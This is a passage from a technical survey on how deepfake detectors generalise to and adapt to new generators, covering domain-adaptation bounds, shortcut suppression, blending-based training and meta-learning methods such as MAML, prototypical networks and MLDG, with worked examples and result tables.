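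Training a classifier to tell source items from target items gives an estimate of the divergence without real-or-fake labels. If the best such classifier of the relevant type is right 65% of the time on equal numbers of source and target items, half the divergence is $2 \times 0.65 - 1 = 0.30$.

The limit does not predict a detector's actual error on the target, as the two-feature example shows. Let A be the source and B the target, each with equal numbers of real and fake images. Half of B's images have a mark that never occurs in A, so half the divergence is 0.5. A classifier that flags either mark makes no mistakes in either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. A detector that flags only A's mark has no source error, so its limit is 0.5, which is also its actual error on B because it misses every fake. The classifier that flags either mark has the same source error and the same limit, but its error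 on B is 0. The theorem does not show which of these two classifiers training will produce.

Suppose the operator adapts the detector to a third generator, C, and adds C's fakes to the source data. If C has its own mark, B's fakes are still unlike anything in the source data, so half the divergence between the source data and B stays at 0.5, however well the detector does on C.

Labelled examples from the target itself do tighten the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues considered training on a weighted average of the two errors, with weight $\alpha$ on the target. The target error then differs from this weighted error by at most

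$$(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}\,d(D_S,D_T)+\lambda\big).$$

With the figures from the first example and $\alpha = 0.5$, the gap is 0.175 instead of 0.35. This helps explain why a few fakes from a new generator can be so useful, but the gap is smaller only for the generator that made them.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that adaptation can fail even when the divergence is zero, because $\lambda$ may still be large. Alignment can itself make $\lambda$ large if it moves B's fakes to where the real items are.

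### Seven years of datasets in order

The chronological study by Fontana and colleagues reached the most pessimistic conclusion about future generators. They simulated 80 months in which a detector kept training as new datasets appeared:

| Dataset | Release | Source of the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepfakeTIMIT | July 2018 | Faceswap-GAN |
| WildDeepfake | October 2020 | Videos from the internet |
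| DFFD | 2020 | Mixed material based on three face datasets |
| FakeAVCeleb | 2021 | Faceswap and FSGAN |
| COCOFake | 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 |
| CIFAKE | February 2024 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |

In each simulated month, the detector trained on 10, 20 or 50 batches of 16 items. Each older dataset was half as likely to be drawn as the next newer one. The experiments covered 618 combinations, with different settings for the networks and update strategies.

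Some detectors kept most of what they had learned. The best was a small image transformer trained with CLS-ER, a form of replay. Its AUC on the datasets released so far averaged 0.915 over the simulation, and it finished at 0.932 on all six datasets, compared with 0.960 for full retraining. On datasets that had not yet been released, it averaged 0.528. Across all the main results, the average on unreleased datasets ranged from 0.469 to 0.573.

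Better retention did not improve results on later datasets. For one network with replay and elastic weight consolidation, increasing the batches from 10 to 50 a month raised the average on past datasets from 0.792 to 0.840, while the average on future ones fell from 0.527 to 0.504.

Fontana and colleagues hypothesise that no detector can generalise to future generators without further training, because each generator has its own imprint. They call this the Non-Universal Deepfake Distribution Hypothesis. As evidence, they report that the best AUC on the next dataset, across all combinations, was only 0.094 above chance. Among detectors that had learned the task reasonably well, the advantage over chance shrank on average to 54% of its size from the next dataset to the one after. They extrapolate from these two figures to estimate that even the best strategy would fall to an AUC of 0.515 after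 three steps.

The last two datasets cast doubt on the idea that the generator's imprint is the main obstacle. If it were, detectors trained on COCOFake should have done well on CIFAKE, because COCOFake already contains images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only generator in CIFAKE. Yet no combination scored above 0.594 on any next dataset. Something else must have changed between the two, such as the real images, the subjects or the processing. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a new generator from that of a new dataset.

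### Shortcuts tied to the forgery method

Two studies from 2026 looked for shortcuts inside trained detectors and then tried to remove them. In the first, on forgery-specific shortcuts, Wang and colleagues had found that a detector's features cluster by generator, so they trained a linear classifier to identify the forgery method from those features. Singular value decomposition of the classifier's weights showed that a few directions carried most of this information. When they used only those directions to tell real from fake, the detector kept most of its AUC on the category of forgery used in training, but its AUC collapsed on the other three.

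Keeping only a few directions of any kind loses information, so the results of suppressing them are stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues did this in two ways. The first acts during training. If the columns of $U$ are the shortcut directions and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the features, training uses

$$g' = g - \alpha\,UU^\top g,$$

which weakens any update along those directions. The second needs no retraining of the detector. It switches off neurons that both influence the verdict and respond strongly to the forgery method.

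The table gives the AUC for detectors trained on DF40's reenactment category, averaged over the three categories they were not trained on: face swaps, entire face synthesis and face editing.

| Network | Original | Suppression during training | Neurons switched off afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.639 | 0.768 | 0.873 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.646 | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.744 |
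| CLIP | 0.753 | 0.764 | 0.760 |

For Xception the gains were large, especially on face editing, where switching off neurons raised the AUC from 0.377 to 0.907. The same step hardly helped ResNet-50, and neither method did much for the two networks that started out better. Combining the methods on Xception lowered the face-editing AUC to 0.764, perhaps because together they removed useful features too. Wang and colleagues tried out settings by testing on categories absent from training. An operator with no fakes from the next generator could not do that, and might choose less suitable settings.

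### Shortcuts tied to the content

CLIP's pre-trained features mostly describe what an image shows. In the second study, Shuai and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned detector falls back on this content when the forgery traces it has learned are missing. They call this semantic fallback.

Their first test measured how strongly features group by person, by subtracting the average similarity between images of different people from the average similarity between images of the same person. In CLIP's last layer, fine-tuning on FaceForensics++ lowered this difference from 0.333 to 0.317 on that dataset. On two unseen datasets the difference rose, from 0.385 to 0.398 on Celeb-DF v2 and from 0.392 to 0.413 on DFDC. These small changes show that fine-tuning left the grouping by person largely intact.

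They then measured how much of each image's features lay in the directions that distinguish people. On all three datasets, that share was higher on average for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This is only a correlation, so they also removed part of the identity component from frozen CLIP features and trained a linear classifier on the rest. Detection scores rose from 66.4% to at most 67.8% on Celeb-DF v2 and from 65.7% to at most 67.0% on DFDC. Removing more of the identity component did not consistently increase the gain.

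In the full method, GSD, a frozen copy of CLIP supplies the main directions of variation in the image content, and the detector subtracts part of its features along those directions in its last four layers. It subtracts more when content takes up a larger share of the features. GSD averaged a video-level AUC of 94.5% on five unseen datasets, compared with 88.0% for plain CLIP and 91.8% for Effort. When trained on ProGAN alone, it averaged 97.3% accuracy on the 19 test sets of a synthetic-image benchmark, compared with 74.6% for CLIP.

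These gains are much larger than those of the simple removal test, and removing content may not account for all of them. When Shuai and colleagues replaced the adaptive subtraction with a fixed one of only 5%, average accuracy on five face datasets fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. How much they removed made little difference, so other parts of the training may have contributed to the lead over plain CLIP. Effort, which preserves the encoder's largest components instead of suppressing them, also does well.

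### When a gain does carry over

GenD's good results across 14 other datasets show that not every generator's imprint is unique. Generators often share components, and a detector that uses the traces of a shared component can work on fakes from systems it was not trained on. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an unmodified Xception trained on entirely synthetic faces had an AUC of 0.991 on face editing, but only 0.770 on face swaps.

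Blending is the best-documented shared step. For each of five datasets, Yermakov and colleagues trained one detector on the real videos and the dataset's own fakes, and another on the same real videos and self-blended images. The table shows each detector's average AUC on the other datasets.

| Training dataset | Its own fakes (%) | Self-blended images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 88.8 | 87.6 |
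| FFIW | 81.5 | 91.7 |
| DeepSpeak v1 | 82.0 | 90.7 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 67.6 | 90.0 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 74.5 | 89.6 |

On four of the five datasets, imitating a step that many generators share worked better than training on actual fakes. FaceForensics++ is the exception, probably because its fakes have prominent blending seams. The detector trained on DeepSpeak v2's fakes scored 99.6% on that dataset and 98.4% on its predecessor, DeepSpeak v1, but 31.6% on DFDM. Celeb-DF++ did poorly as training data despite its 22 generators, so the number of generators matters less than what the detector learns from them.

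Yermakov and colleagues then trained a detector called BlenD on 25,000 varied real faces and self-blended versions of them, with no deepfakes in the training data. It averaged 91.3% on 15 datasets, slightly ahead of GenD at 90.4%.

This kind of transfer stops when the new generator lacks the shared step. DeepSpeak v2 allows a fairly close comparison because it includes six generators in one dataset. Six detectors averaged AUCs of 89.8%, 80.7% and 78.1% on the three generators that paste the new face back into the frame, and 69.7%, 68.4% and 60.9% on the three that do not. The generators differ in other ways too, so pasting may not explain the whole gap. On another dataset, RedFace, GenD scored 99.6% on face swaps and 23.9% on entirely synthetic faces.

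For wholly generated images, training a detector on weaknesses that are shared across generators can also help. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) steers a single generator towards realistic images that are hard for the detector to classify, then trains the detector on them. This improved detection of other generators, and the hard images resembled the output of DALL-E 3, Midjourney and FLUX. According to the paper, detection should improve little for a generator whose images lie outside the explored regions.

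Even when two generators share a component, a detector's results on one may not predict its results on the other. Gushchin and colleagues trained 14 detectors on images from many recent generators. Images from Playground v2.5, which was not in the training data, were easier to detect than images from several generators that were. Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo use the same autoencoder as FLUX, but their images were harder to detect than those of FLUX.1-dev. Later stages may hide or change the autoencoder's traces, though the comparison can't establish the cause. In a related analysis of seven generators, average AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators but only 0.05 between types of image content.

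A detector's gain carries over to a new generator when the new fakes contain a trace that the detector already relies on, the trace is strong enough to detect, and the new real material lacks it. This is more likely when the old and new generators share a component, or when the detector was trained on varied generators or on imitations of a step that many generators share. A high score on the latest generator is weak evidence that the gain will carry over, because the detector may rely on a mark that only that generator leaves. An operator can sometimes find out whether a new system pastes faces back into existing frames or generates the whole frame, and choose a detector accordingly. Even then, the Kandinsky 5 result is a reason to test the detector on samples from the new system before relying on it.

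## Meta-learning for adaptation from a few samples

Meta-learning trains a detector to adapt from a few samples, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts from a detector that was trained without regard to later updates. The training uses many small adaptation tasks made from known generators, and adjusts the detector's parameters so that a few samples are enough to do well on each task. Adapting to a new generator should then resemble the training tasks, so a few samples should again be enough.

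### Episodes, support sets and query sets

Each of these small tasks, called an episode, has two sets of labelled items. The detector adapts to the support set and is then tested on the query set. Since the query items play no part in the adaptation, the loss on them shows whether what the detector learned applies to other items of the same kind.

*Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) builds an episode by picking a few classes at random and drawing separate support and query items from each. A "shot" is one support item per class, so five real and five fake recordings make a five-shot support set. Training usually worked best with the same number of shots as the later task, but with more classes.

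For deepfakes, researchers often treat each training generator as a separate class and real material as another. In an episode, the detector may then have to tell apart three classes, such as real speech, the output of one generator and the output of a second. When the operator adapts the detector, there are only two classes, real and fake.

### MAML: training a starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method known as MAML. It has two nested loops. For each episode $i$, the inner loop starts from the shared parameters $\theta$ and takes one or more steps on the support loss:

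$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta).$$

The outer loop measures the loss of each adapted copy on its query set and changes the shared starting point:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i').$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. Training discards the adapted copies and keeps only the starting point. To adapt the detector to a new generator, the operator runs only the inner loop.

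MAML can choose a starting point that is a worse detector than pooled training's before adaptation but a better one afterwards. For example, suppose a detector has a single parameter $\theta$, and its losses on two generators are $L_A = \theta^2$ and $L_B = \tfrac14(\theta-1)^2$ for both support and query items. Pooled training minimises their sum and ends at $\theta = 0.2$, with a total loss of 0.20. From there, one inner step on each generator's samples, with step size $\alpha = 0.5$, removes the loss on A but leaves 0.09 on B. MAML ends at $\theta = 1$, where the total loss before adaptation is 1. All of that loss is on A, and one step on A's samples removes it, while the loss on B is already zero.

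The outer gradient has to pass through the inner step, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{query}}(\theta') = (I-\alpha H)\,\nabla L^{\text{query}}(\theta'),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the support loss. First-order MAML saves time and memory by leaving out $\alpha H$. Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Dataset*, tried the full version on a large collection of images, but it often ran out of memory, so they used the first-order one.

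### Prototypical networks: comparing with an average

Prototypical networks adapt without any further training. The encoder $e$ turns each support item into features, and the average for each class $k$ is its prototype, or centre:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x\in S_k} e(x).$$

A new item gets a probability for each class according to its squared distance from the centres:

$$p(k\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert e(x)-c_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\lVert e(x)-c_j\rVert^2\big)}.$$

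Suppose there is only one feature, the real centre is at 0, the fake centre is at 2, and a new item is at 1.5. The squared distances are 2.25 and 0.25, so the probability of "fake" is

$$\frac{e^{-0.25}}{e^{-0.25}+e^{-2.25}} \approx 88\%.$$

The decision boundary lies halfway between the centres, at 1. Meta-training adjusts the encoder so that query items land near the right centre.

Averaging features into a class centre needs few samples but gains little from more. If $\sigma$ is the spread of the features, the error in a centre is about $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$ with $K$ samples, or $0.32\sigma$ with ten and $0.1\sigma$ with 100. Beyond 100 samples, the remaining mistakes come from overlapping features, which a more exact average cannot separate. A single centre for all fakes also fails when different kinds of fakes lie on opposite sides of the real items. If one generator's fakes are at −2, another's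 are at 2 and the real items are at 0, the fake centre is also at 0.

### ProtoMAML and the value of episodes

Squaring out the distance shows that a prototypical network is a linear classifier:

$$-\lVert e(x)-c_k\rVert^2 = 2c_k^\top e(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2 + \text{a term equal for all classes}.$$

Triantafillou and colleagues introduced ProtoMAML, which sets the classifier's initial weights to $2c_k$ and its initial bias to $-\lVert c_k\rVert^2$, then takes MAML's inner steps. The averages $c_k$ are a sensible first guess, and the gradient steps can then change the features.

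One study compared seven methods on ten image datasets. After training on eight of these, first-order ProtoMAML had the best average rank, 1.5, followed by prototypical networks at 2.85, ordinary fine-tuning at 3.6 and first-order MAML at 4.25. Prototypical networks and ProtoMAML did best with very few examples, but fine-tuning improved faster as the number of examples grew. Results differed on the two datasets with no classes in training. Fine-tuning was more accurate on traffic signs, at 66.7% against 52.4% for ProtoMAML, while ProtoMAML was more accurate on MSCOCO, at 41.7% against 35.2%.

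Episodic training contributed less than these ranks suggest. Triantafillou and colleagues also trained encoders in the ordinary way and used the prototype or ProtoMAML calculation only at test time. Episodic training usually did slightly better than this when all the training images came from ImageNet. With all eight training datasets, the advantage often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes did worse.

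Other results on ordinary images are mixed. *Unraveling Meta-Learning* (2020) reports that meta-learned features beat conventionally trained ones from the same architecture with every fine-tuning algorithm tested. *Lessons learned from the NeurIPS 2021 MetaDL challenge* (2022) reports that fine-tuning without episodes dominated the 2021 competition. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) may explain part of the disagreement. Using the same architecture and optimiser for both methods, it found that ordinary pre-training was better on average when the data had little diversity, and MAML was better when the data were highly diverse. Deepfake detectors often train on fakes from only a few generators, which is the less favourable case for MAML.

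### Six speech generators and In-the-Wild

In *Meta-Learning Approaches for Improving Detection of Unseen Speech Deepfakes*, Kukanov, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) applied prototypical networks and ProtoMAML to speech. They trained on the six generators in the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set, four for text-to-speech and two for voice conversion. They froze the wav2vec 2.0 encoder and trained only the 457,224 parameters of the network on top. Each episode used three of the seven classes, which allows only 35 combinations, with five support and five query recordings per class.

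To adapt the detector, they drew real and fake recordings at random from the target dataset and measured the EER on the rest, repeating this nine times. ProtoMAML took one inner step during training but 25 during adaptation. Its EER on In-the-Wild fell from 24.42% with the fewest samples to 17.89% with 16 per class and 16.29% with 96. The prototypical network's EER fell from 26.05% to 21.37% with 16 per class, and only to 20.94% with 256.

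The table compares EERs in per cent with those of detectors that used no target samples.

| Detector | Target samples per class | ASVspoof 2021 LA | ASVspoof 2021 DF | In-the-Wild | FakeAVCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, frozen encoder | 0 | 11.39 | 8.35 | 21.67 | 6.07 |
| Ordinary training, whole network | 0 | 7.04 | 4.49 | 13.93 | 7.44 |
| Prototypical network | 96 | 4.56 | 7.65 | 21.04 | 10.35 |
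| ProtoMAML, 25 steps | 96 | 6.39 | 6.05 | 16.29 | 5.55 |

ProtoMAML beat the frozen-encoder baseline on all four datasets. The fully trained detector did better than ProtoMAML on In-the-Wild and ASVspoof 2021 DF, even though it had no samples from the target. On FakeAVCeleb, the prototypical network did worse than both detectors that had no target samples.

After 5,000 adaptation steps, ProtoMAML's EER on In-the-Wild fell to 10.42%, 3.5 points below the fully trained detector's 13.93%. The paper's abstract compares it with the frozen baseline's 21.67%, which makes the error look halved. Adaptation used 96 samples per class, or 192 recordings in total, but the abstract mentions only 96.

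Even those 3.5 points may overstate the gain. Kukanov, Laakkonen and colleagues varied the number of steps only on In-the-Wild, so they chose the best setting using the test data. The dataset has only 58 speakers, so with 192 recordings drawn at random, most speakers probably appear in both the support set and the test set. The detector could then have learned about these speakers and their recording conditions. The real speech in In-the-Wild also differs from that in the training data, so part of the gain may come from adapting to real speech rather than to new generators.

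Adaptation took 5,000 steps, far more than the single step used in training, so the procedure looks much like ordinary fine-tuning from an unusual starting point. The comparison doesn't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same 192 recordings, so it can't show how much the meta-learned starting point helped.

*Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA* (2025) and Kukanov and colleagues (2026) later turned to MLDG, which uses no samples from the target. *Conflict-Aware Meta-Learning for Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) examines which simulated tasks are useful. Accuracy on the ASVspoof 2019 LA development set was 67.1% when the generators on both sides of the split came from ASVspoof 5, and 95.0% when three of them came from ASVspoof 2019 LA. The paper attributes the difference to the larger gap between the simulated domains. But the 2019 LA development set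 uses the same six generators as the 2019 LA training set, so the better model had already trained on three of them.

### Prototypes against ordinary fine-tuning

Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared prototypical networks with ordinary fine-tuning in *Rapidly Adapting to New Voice Spoofing*. They used the same kind of encoder and classifier as the 2024 study and also trained on ASVspoof 2019. Their prototypical network replaces the plain average of a class's support items with an attention layer, which computes the class's centre from all the items together. For ordinary fine-tuning, they updated the whole network on the same number of samples, holding back 30% of them to decide when to stop.

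The first six rows of the table come from ShiftySpeech, a collection that varies the vocoder, language and recording conditions. All figures are EERs in per cent, and the last row is the unweighted average of the seven above it.

| Target | No samples | Fine-tuning, 10 per class | Prototypes, 10 per class | Fine-tuning, 100 per class | Prototypes, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 22.15 | 26.60 | 15.03 | 4.33 | 14.84 |
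| Mandarin | 26.25 | 41.53 | 25.29 | 13.58 | 24.52 |
| English speakers | 32.40 | 39.31 | 26.61 | 13.31 | 26.24 |
| Audiobooks | 34.58 | 45.97 | 26.20 | 17.61 | 25.59 |
| Podcasts | 34.63 | 45.69 | 34.23 | 24.18 | 33.15 |
| YouTube | 38.56 | 46.19 | 35.11 | 33.04 | 32.60 |
| In-the-Wild | 11.19 | 24.34 | 18.56 | 4.71 | 18.56 |
| Average | 28.5 | 38.5 | 25.9 | 15.8 | 25.1 |

With ten samples per class, fine-tuning made the detector worse on every target, while prototypes helped on six of the seven. With 100, fine-tuning did far better than prototypes on every target except YouTube, and the prototype results had hardly changed. Triantafillou and colleagues saw the same pattern on ordinary images.

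On In-the-Wild, prototypes had a higher EER than the detector given no samples. Their EER was 18.56% with 5, 10 and 100 samples, which is odd for an average over 100 random draws. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 samples per class reached 4.71%, less than half of ProtoMAML's best result with 96. The two aren't directly comparable, since Garg and colleagues fine-tuned the entire encoder, while ProtoMAML updated only the small network on top. Still, a meta-learning method with about 100 samples now has to beat 4.71%.

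The ten-sample results are less conclusive. Holding back 30% of the recordings left about seven per class for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning learning rate of 0.0001 was 100 times the rate Kukanov, Laakkonen and colleagues had used to train the same network. A lower rate or a frozen encoder might have prevented some of the damage.

The attention layer also mattered. On CodecFake, a collection of speech passed through various codecs, the EER was 38.3% without samples and 30.6% with ten samples and attention. With plain averages instead of attention, it was 38.8%. On ASVspoof 2021 LA, though, prototypes with attention raised the EER from 8.1% to 11.4%, so an operator should check whether the adapted detector is better before using it.

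### Forgery Guided Learning: a learned update rule for faces

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Forgery Guided Learning Strategy with Dual Perception Network for Deepfake Cross-domain Detection*, adapt a face detector with an update rule that is itself partly learned. An ordinary gradient step uses one learning rate for the whole network. Forgery Guided Learning (FGL) instead computes

$$\theta_{i+1} = w_i\odot\theta_i - l_i\odot\nabla L(\theta_i).$$

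For each layer of the detector, a small two-layer network uses the average size of that layer's weights and gradients to produce a factor $w_i$, which controls how much of the old weights to keep, and a learning rate $l_i$. The loss combines the original training data with the few new samples to limit forgetting, and adds a term that compares features with one another.

In the main test, the detector was trained on three of the generators in FaceForensics++ and adapted to the fourth. The table gives single-image results, in per cent, without and with a five-shot support set.

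| Generator left out | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | AUC without | AUC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 83.1 | 81.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Face2Face | 63.5 | 71.3 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| FaceSwap | 52.6 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| NeuralTextures | 54.6 | 64.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

According to the paper, the average AUC rose from 72.53% to 74.64%, although the four adapted scores average 74.99%. Accuracy rose by more, about 4.5 points on average and almost 10 on NeuralTextures. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a better-placed threshold rather than better ranking of fake and real images, and moving the threshold needs no retraining. On FaceSwap, the adapted detector was still not far above chance.

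More samples did not reliably help. The AUC on NeuralTextures was 73.0% with one shot and 70.5% with five, and on Face2Face the one-shot and five-shot results were nearly equal. Jia and colleagues give one figure for each setting and don't report how it varies with the choice of samples. With so few samples, that variation could easily account for differences of this size. Like the 2024 speech study, theirs gives no result for plain fine-tuning on the same samples.

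The paper also reports an average AUC of 79.8% on four other datasets, compared with 74.5% for the next best detector. That test used no support set, so the result reflects the detector's network design, which also analyses frequencies, and doesn't test FGL's update rule.

### Few-shot detectors of synthetic images

*Few-Shot Learner Generalizes Across AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents FSD, a prototypical network for detecting wholly generated images. Each generator has its own centre, which avoids averaging unlike fakes. The experiments used GenImage, merged its three closely related Stable Diffusion generators into one class, and left out each of the six resulting classes in turn. FSD compares an image with the centres of the known generators and of real images when it has no samples from the left-out generator. With ten samples, it compares the image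 only with the new generator's centre and the real one.

The last column of the table shows FSD's average accuracy on the same generator when it was part of the training data.

| Generator | Left out, no samples (%) | Left out, 10 samples (%) | Included in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 75.1 | 80.9 | 86.4 |
| GLIDE | 93.9 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| ADM | 74.1 | 79.2 | 97.9 |
| Stable Diffusion | 88.0 | 88.8 | 96.5 |
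| VQDM | 69.1 | 76.2 | 98.1 |
| BigGAN | 62.1 | 82.2 | 88.8 |
| Average | 77.1 | 84.1 | 94.6 |

Ten samples closed less than half of the gap on average. They helped most on BigGAN, the only GAN, and least on Stable Diffusion. On ADM, accuracy was lower with one sample (62.6%) than with none, but reached 81.7% with 200. Wu and colleagues acknowledge FSD remains weak on generators very different from those in training. Its ten-sample test also assumes the operator knows which generator to suspect, because the detector compares each image only with that generator's centre and the real one.

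FSD's lead over earlier detectors did not hold in a newer, broader test. In *Fleet*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected images from 64 generators, 20 of them closed commercial systems. FSD averaged 75.9% accuracy with ten samples from each generator, while PLM, a detector given no samples, reached 88.2%. This gap isn't evidence against prototypes as such, because FSD uses ResNet-50, an older and smaller encoder than those in most current detectors.

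That paper's new method, also called Fleet, averaged 87.0% with one sample, 90.9% with five and 92.6% with ten. It applies LoRA to a DINOv3 encoder and splits the features into eight groups, which pre-training divides between real and generated images. During adaptation, an extra loss keeps new fakes from activating the groups meant for real images. Fleet still compares each image with prototypes at the end, but its pre-training uses ordinary batches rather than episodes.

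Most of Fleet's performance doesn't depend on its special design. On eight difficult generators, Fleet averaged 93.3%, while plain LoRA fine-tuning with the same encoder and stored images averaged 91.4%. The stored images matter more than the design. Fleet replays 1,000 images from the original training data alongside the new samples, and its accuracy fell by almost 14 points when it had only 20 stored images.

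### Faster adaptation or broader generalisation?

Nearly all of these experiments test an adapted detector on the generator or dataset that supplied its samples, so they can show that it adapts quickly, but not that it has become better at detecting anything else. FSD's 77.1% without samples is some evidence of generalisation, since LaRE², the best earlier detector in the comparison, scored 72.5%. However, FSD trained on all the generators except the one left out, while each LaRE² classifier trained on only one, and that difference alone could explain the lead.

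A small experiment with Fleet comes closest to testing whether adaptation carries over. Wang, Liu and colleagues adapted one detector to five generators in turn and measured its accuracy before and after each update.

| Generator, in order | Before its update (%) | After its update (%) | After all five updates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 70.1 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
| SDXL | 83.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.6 | 88.1 | 91.0 |
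| CogView4 | 79.3 | 83.7 | 84.2 |
| Seedream 4.0 | 76.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

Fleet lost almost no accuracy on the earlier generators, and later updates even improved its accuracy on GPT-4o by about three points, so the generators must share some traces. But after four updates, its accuracy in the test on the fifth generator was still only 76.5%, so it needed another update. There is no figure for the original detector on that generator, so the earlier updates may have helped a little.

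Meta-learning from a few samples is therefore best seen as a way to adapt faster. It is most useful in the first days after a new generator appears, when an operator has perhaps ten confirmed fakes and ordinary fine-tuning can make the detector worse. In the speech experiments, ordinary fine-tuning worked better once there were about 100 samples per class.

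## Meta-learning for generators never seen in training

When a new generator appears, an operator may have no confirmed fakes from it, so the detector has to work without further training. MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalisation) trains a detector for that situation. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for recognising objects in pictures of different styles. Each training step updates a temporary copy of the network on some of the known domains (here, generators), then checks whether that update also helps on the others. MAML instead checks each update on more items from the same generator.

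### The steps of MLDG

Suppose the training data contain fakes from generators A, B, C and D, each with matching real images. One training step works as follows:

1. Split the generators at random, for example with A, B and C in the training part and D in the check part.
2. Compute the average loss on the training part, $F(\theta)$, and its gradient.
3. Take a temporary step with inner step size $\alpha$, which gives $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)$.
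4. Compute the average loss on the check part with the temporary weights, $G(\theta')$.
5. Return to the original weights $\theta$ and update them, with outer step size $\gamma$, to lower $F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta')$. The check weight $\beta$ sets how much the check loss counts.
6. Discard $\theta'$ and draw a new split.

Papers usually call the two parts "meta-train" and "meta-test". The check part is still training data, because its labels change the weights and every generator appears in both parts during training. A low check loss is therefore no evidence that the detector works on a new generator. After training, the operator uses $\theta$ without updating it further.

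Over many steps, MLDG minimises

$$F(\theta) + \beta\,G\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big).$$

As with MAML, the gradient of the second term is $(I - \alpha H_F)\,\nabla G(\theta')$, where $H_F$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which take a lot of computation. *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization* (Qin, Lee and Tu, 2026) therefore uses first-order MLDG, which leaves out $\alpha H_F$. This treats the temporary step as a fixed shift but still evaluates the check gradient at $\theta'$.

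### One step in numbers

Suppose a detector has a single parameter $x$, a training loss of $(x-1)^2$ and a check loss of $(x-3)^2$. It starts at $x = 0$, with an inner step of 0.1, a check weight of 0.5 and an outer step of 0.1. The slope of the training loss is −2 at the start, so the temporary step moves the parameter to $x' = 0.2$. The slope of the check loss is −5.6 at $x'$, compared with −6 at $x = 0$. Full MLDG also multiplies −5.6 by $1 - 0.1 \times 2 = 0.8$, which gives −4.48.

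| Method | Training slope | Check slope | Training slope + half the check slope | New $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted pooled training | −2 | −6 | −5 | 0.50 |
| First-order MLDG | −2 | −5.6 | −4.8 | 0.48 |
| Full MLDG | −2 | −4.48 | −4.24 | 0.424 |

The three methods differ only because of the inner update, so with an inner step of zero they would all move to 0.50. If the two losses swap roles at random, all three settle around $x = 2$, halfway between the two minima. The example shows how the methods compute a step, but it doesn't show whether any of them finds a better detector.

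Li, Yang and colleagues tested the role of the inner update by training on three of four image styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and testing on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% with pooled training, 67.9% with MLDG and an inner step of zero, and 70.0% with full MLDG. Most of the gain came from the inner update. The gain was largest on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.1% to 59.0%. They report one figure per setting for these images, without the variation between training runs.

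### Why agreement between gradients might help

For a small inner step, a Taylor expansion of the check loss gives

$$G(\theta - \alpha\nabla F) \approx G(\theta) - \alpha\,\nabla F^\top\nabla G,$$

so MLDG approximately minimises

$$F(\theta) + \beta G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\,\nabla F^\top\nabla G.$$

In the worked example, this comes to $1 + 4.5 - 0.6 = 4.9$, and the exact value is 4.92. The first two terms alone amount to training on the pooled data with weighted losses. The third favours model weights at which the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers one loss also lowers the other.

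The detector with two generator-specific marks shows why this might favour shared cues. Fakes from generator A have a mark $u = 1$, fakes from B have a mark $v = 1$, and both have a faint common trace $z = 0.2$. If the detector starts by giving every item a probability of 50%, its gradient on A's data is proportional to $(1, 0, 0.2)$ and its gradient on B's data to $(0, 1, 0.2)$. The dot product of these vectors, $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, comes entirely from the common trace, and the cosine of the angle between them is also about 0.04. If an earlier layer learned to amplify the common trace to 0.5, the cosine would rise to 0.2. MLDG rewards that change, which should also help the detector on a third generator that leaves the same trace.

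A linear classifier on a frozen encoder cannot amplify a feature before classifying it, so this mechanism needs trainable layers before the classifier. The picture experiments are consistent with this, since MLDG reached 68.9% when Li, Yang and colleagues applied it only to the last, fully connected layers and 70.0% when they applied it to the whole network.

Agreement between gradients may not be the whole explanation. The dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them, and gradients tend to be longer where the detector fits its data badly. In the worked example, the dot product is 12 at $x = 0$ but only 5 at $x = 0.5$, which is why full MLDG takes a shorter step than pooled training. Li, Yang and colleagues tried a version that rewards only the angle, and its accuracy was 68.4%, lower than that of ordinary MLDG.

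First-order MLDG also keeps only part of the effect. The gradient of the dot product $\nabla F \cdot \nabla G$ has two terms, $H_G\nabla F$ and $H_F\nabla G$, and the first-order approximation drops the second. When domains swap roles at random, half of the push towards agreement between their gradients remains on average.

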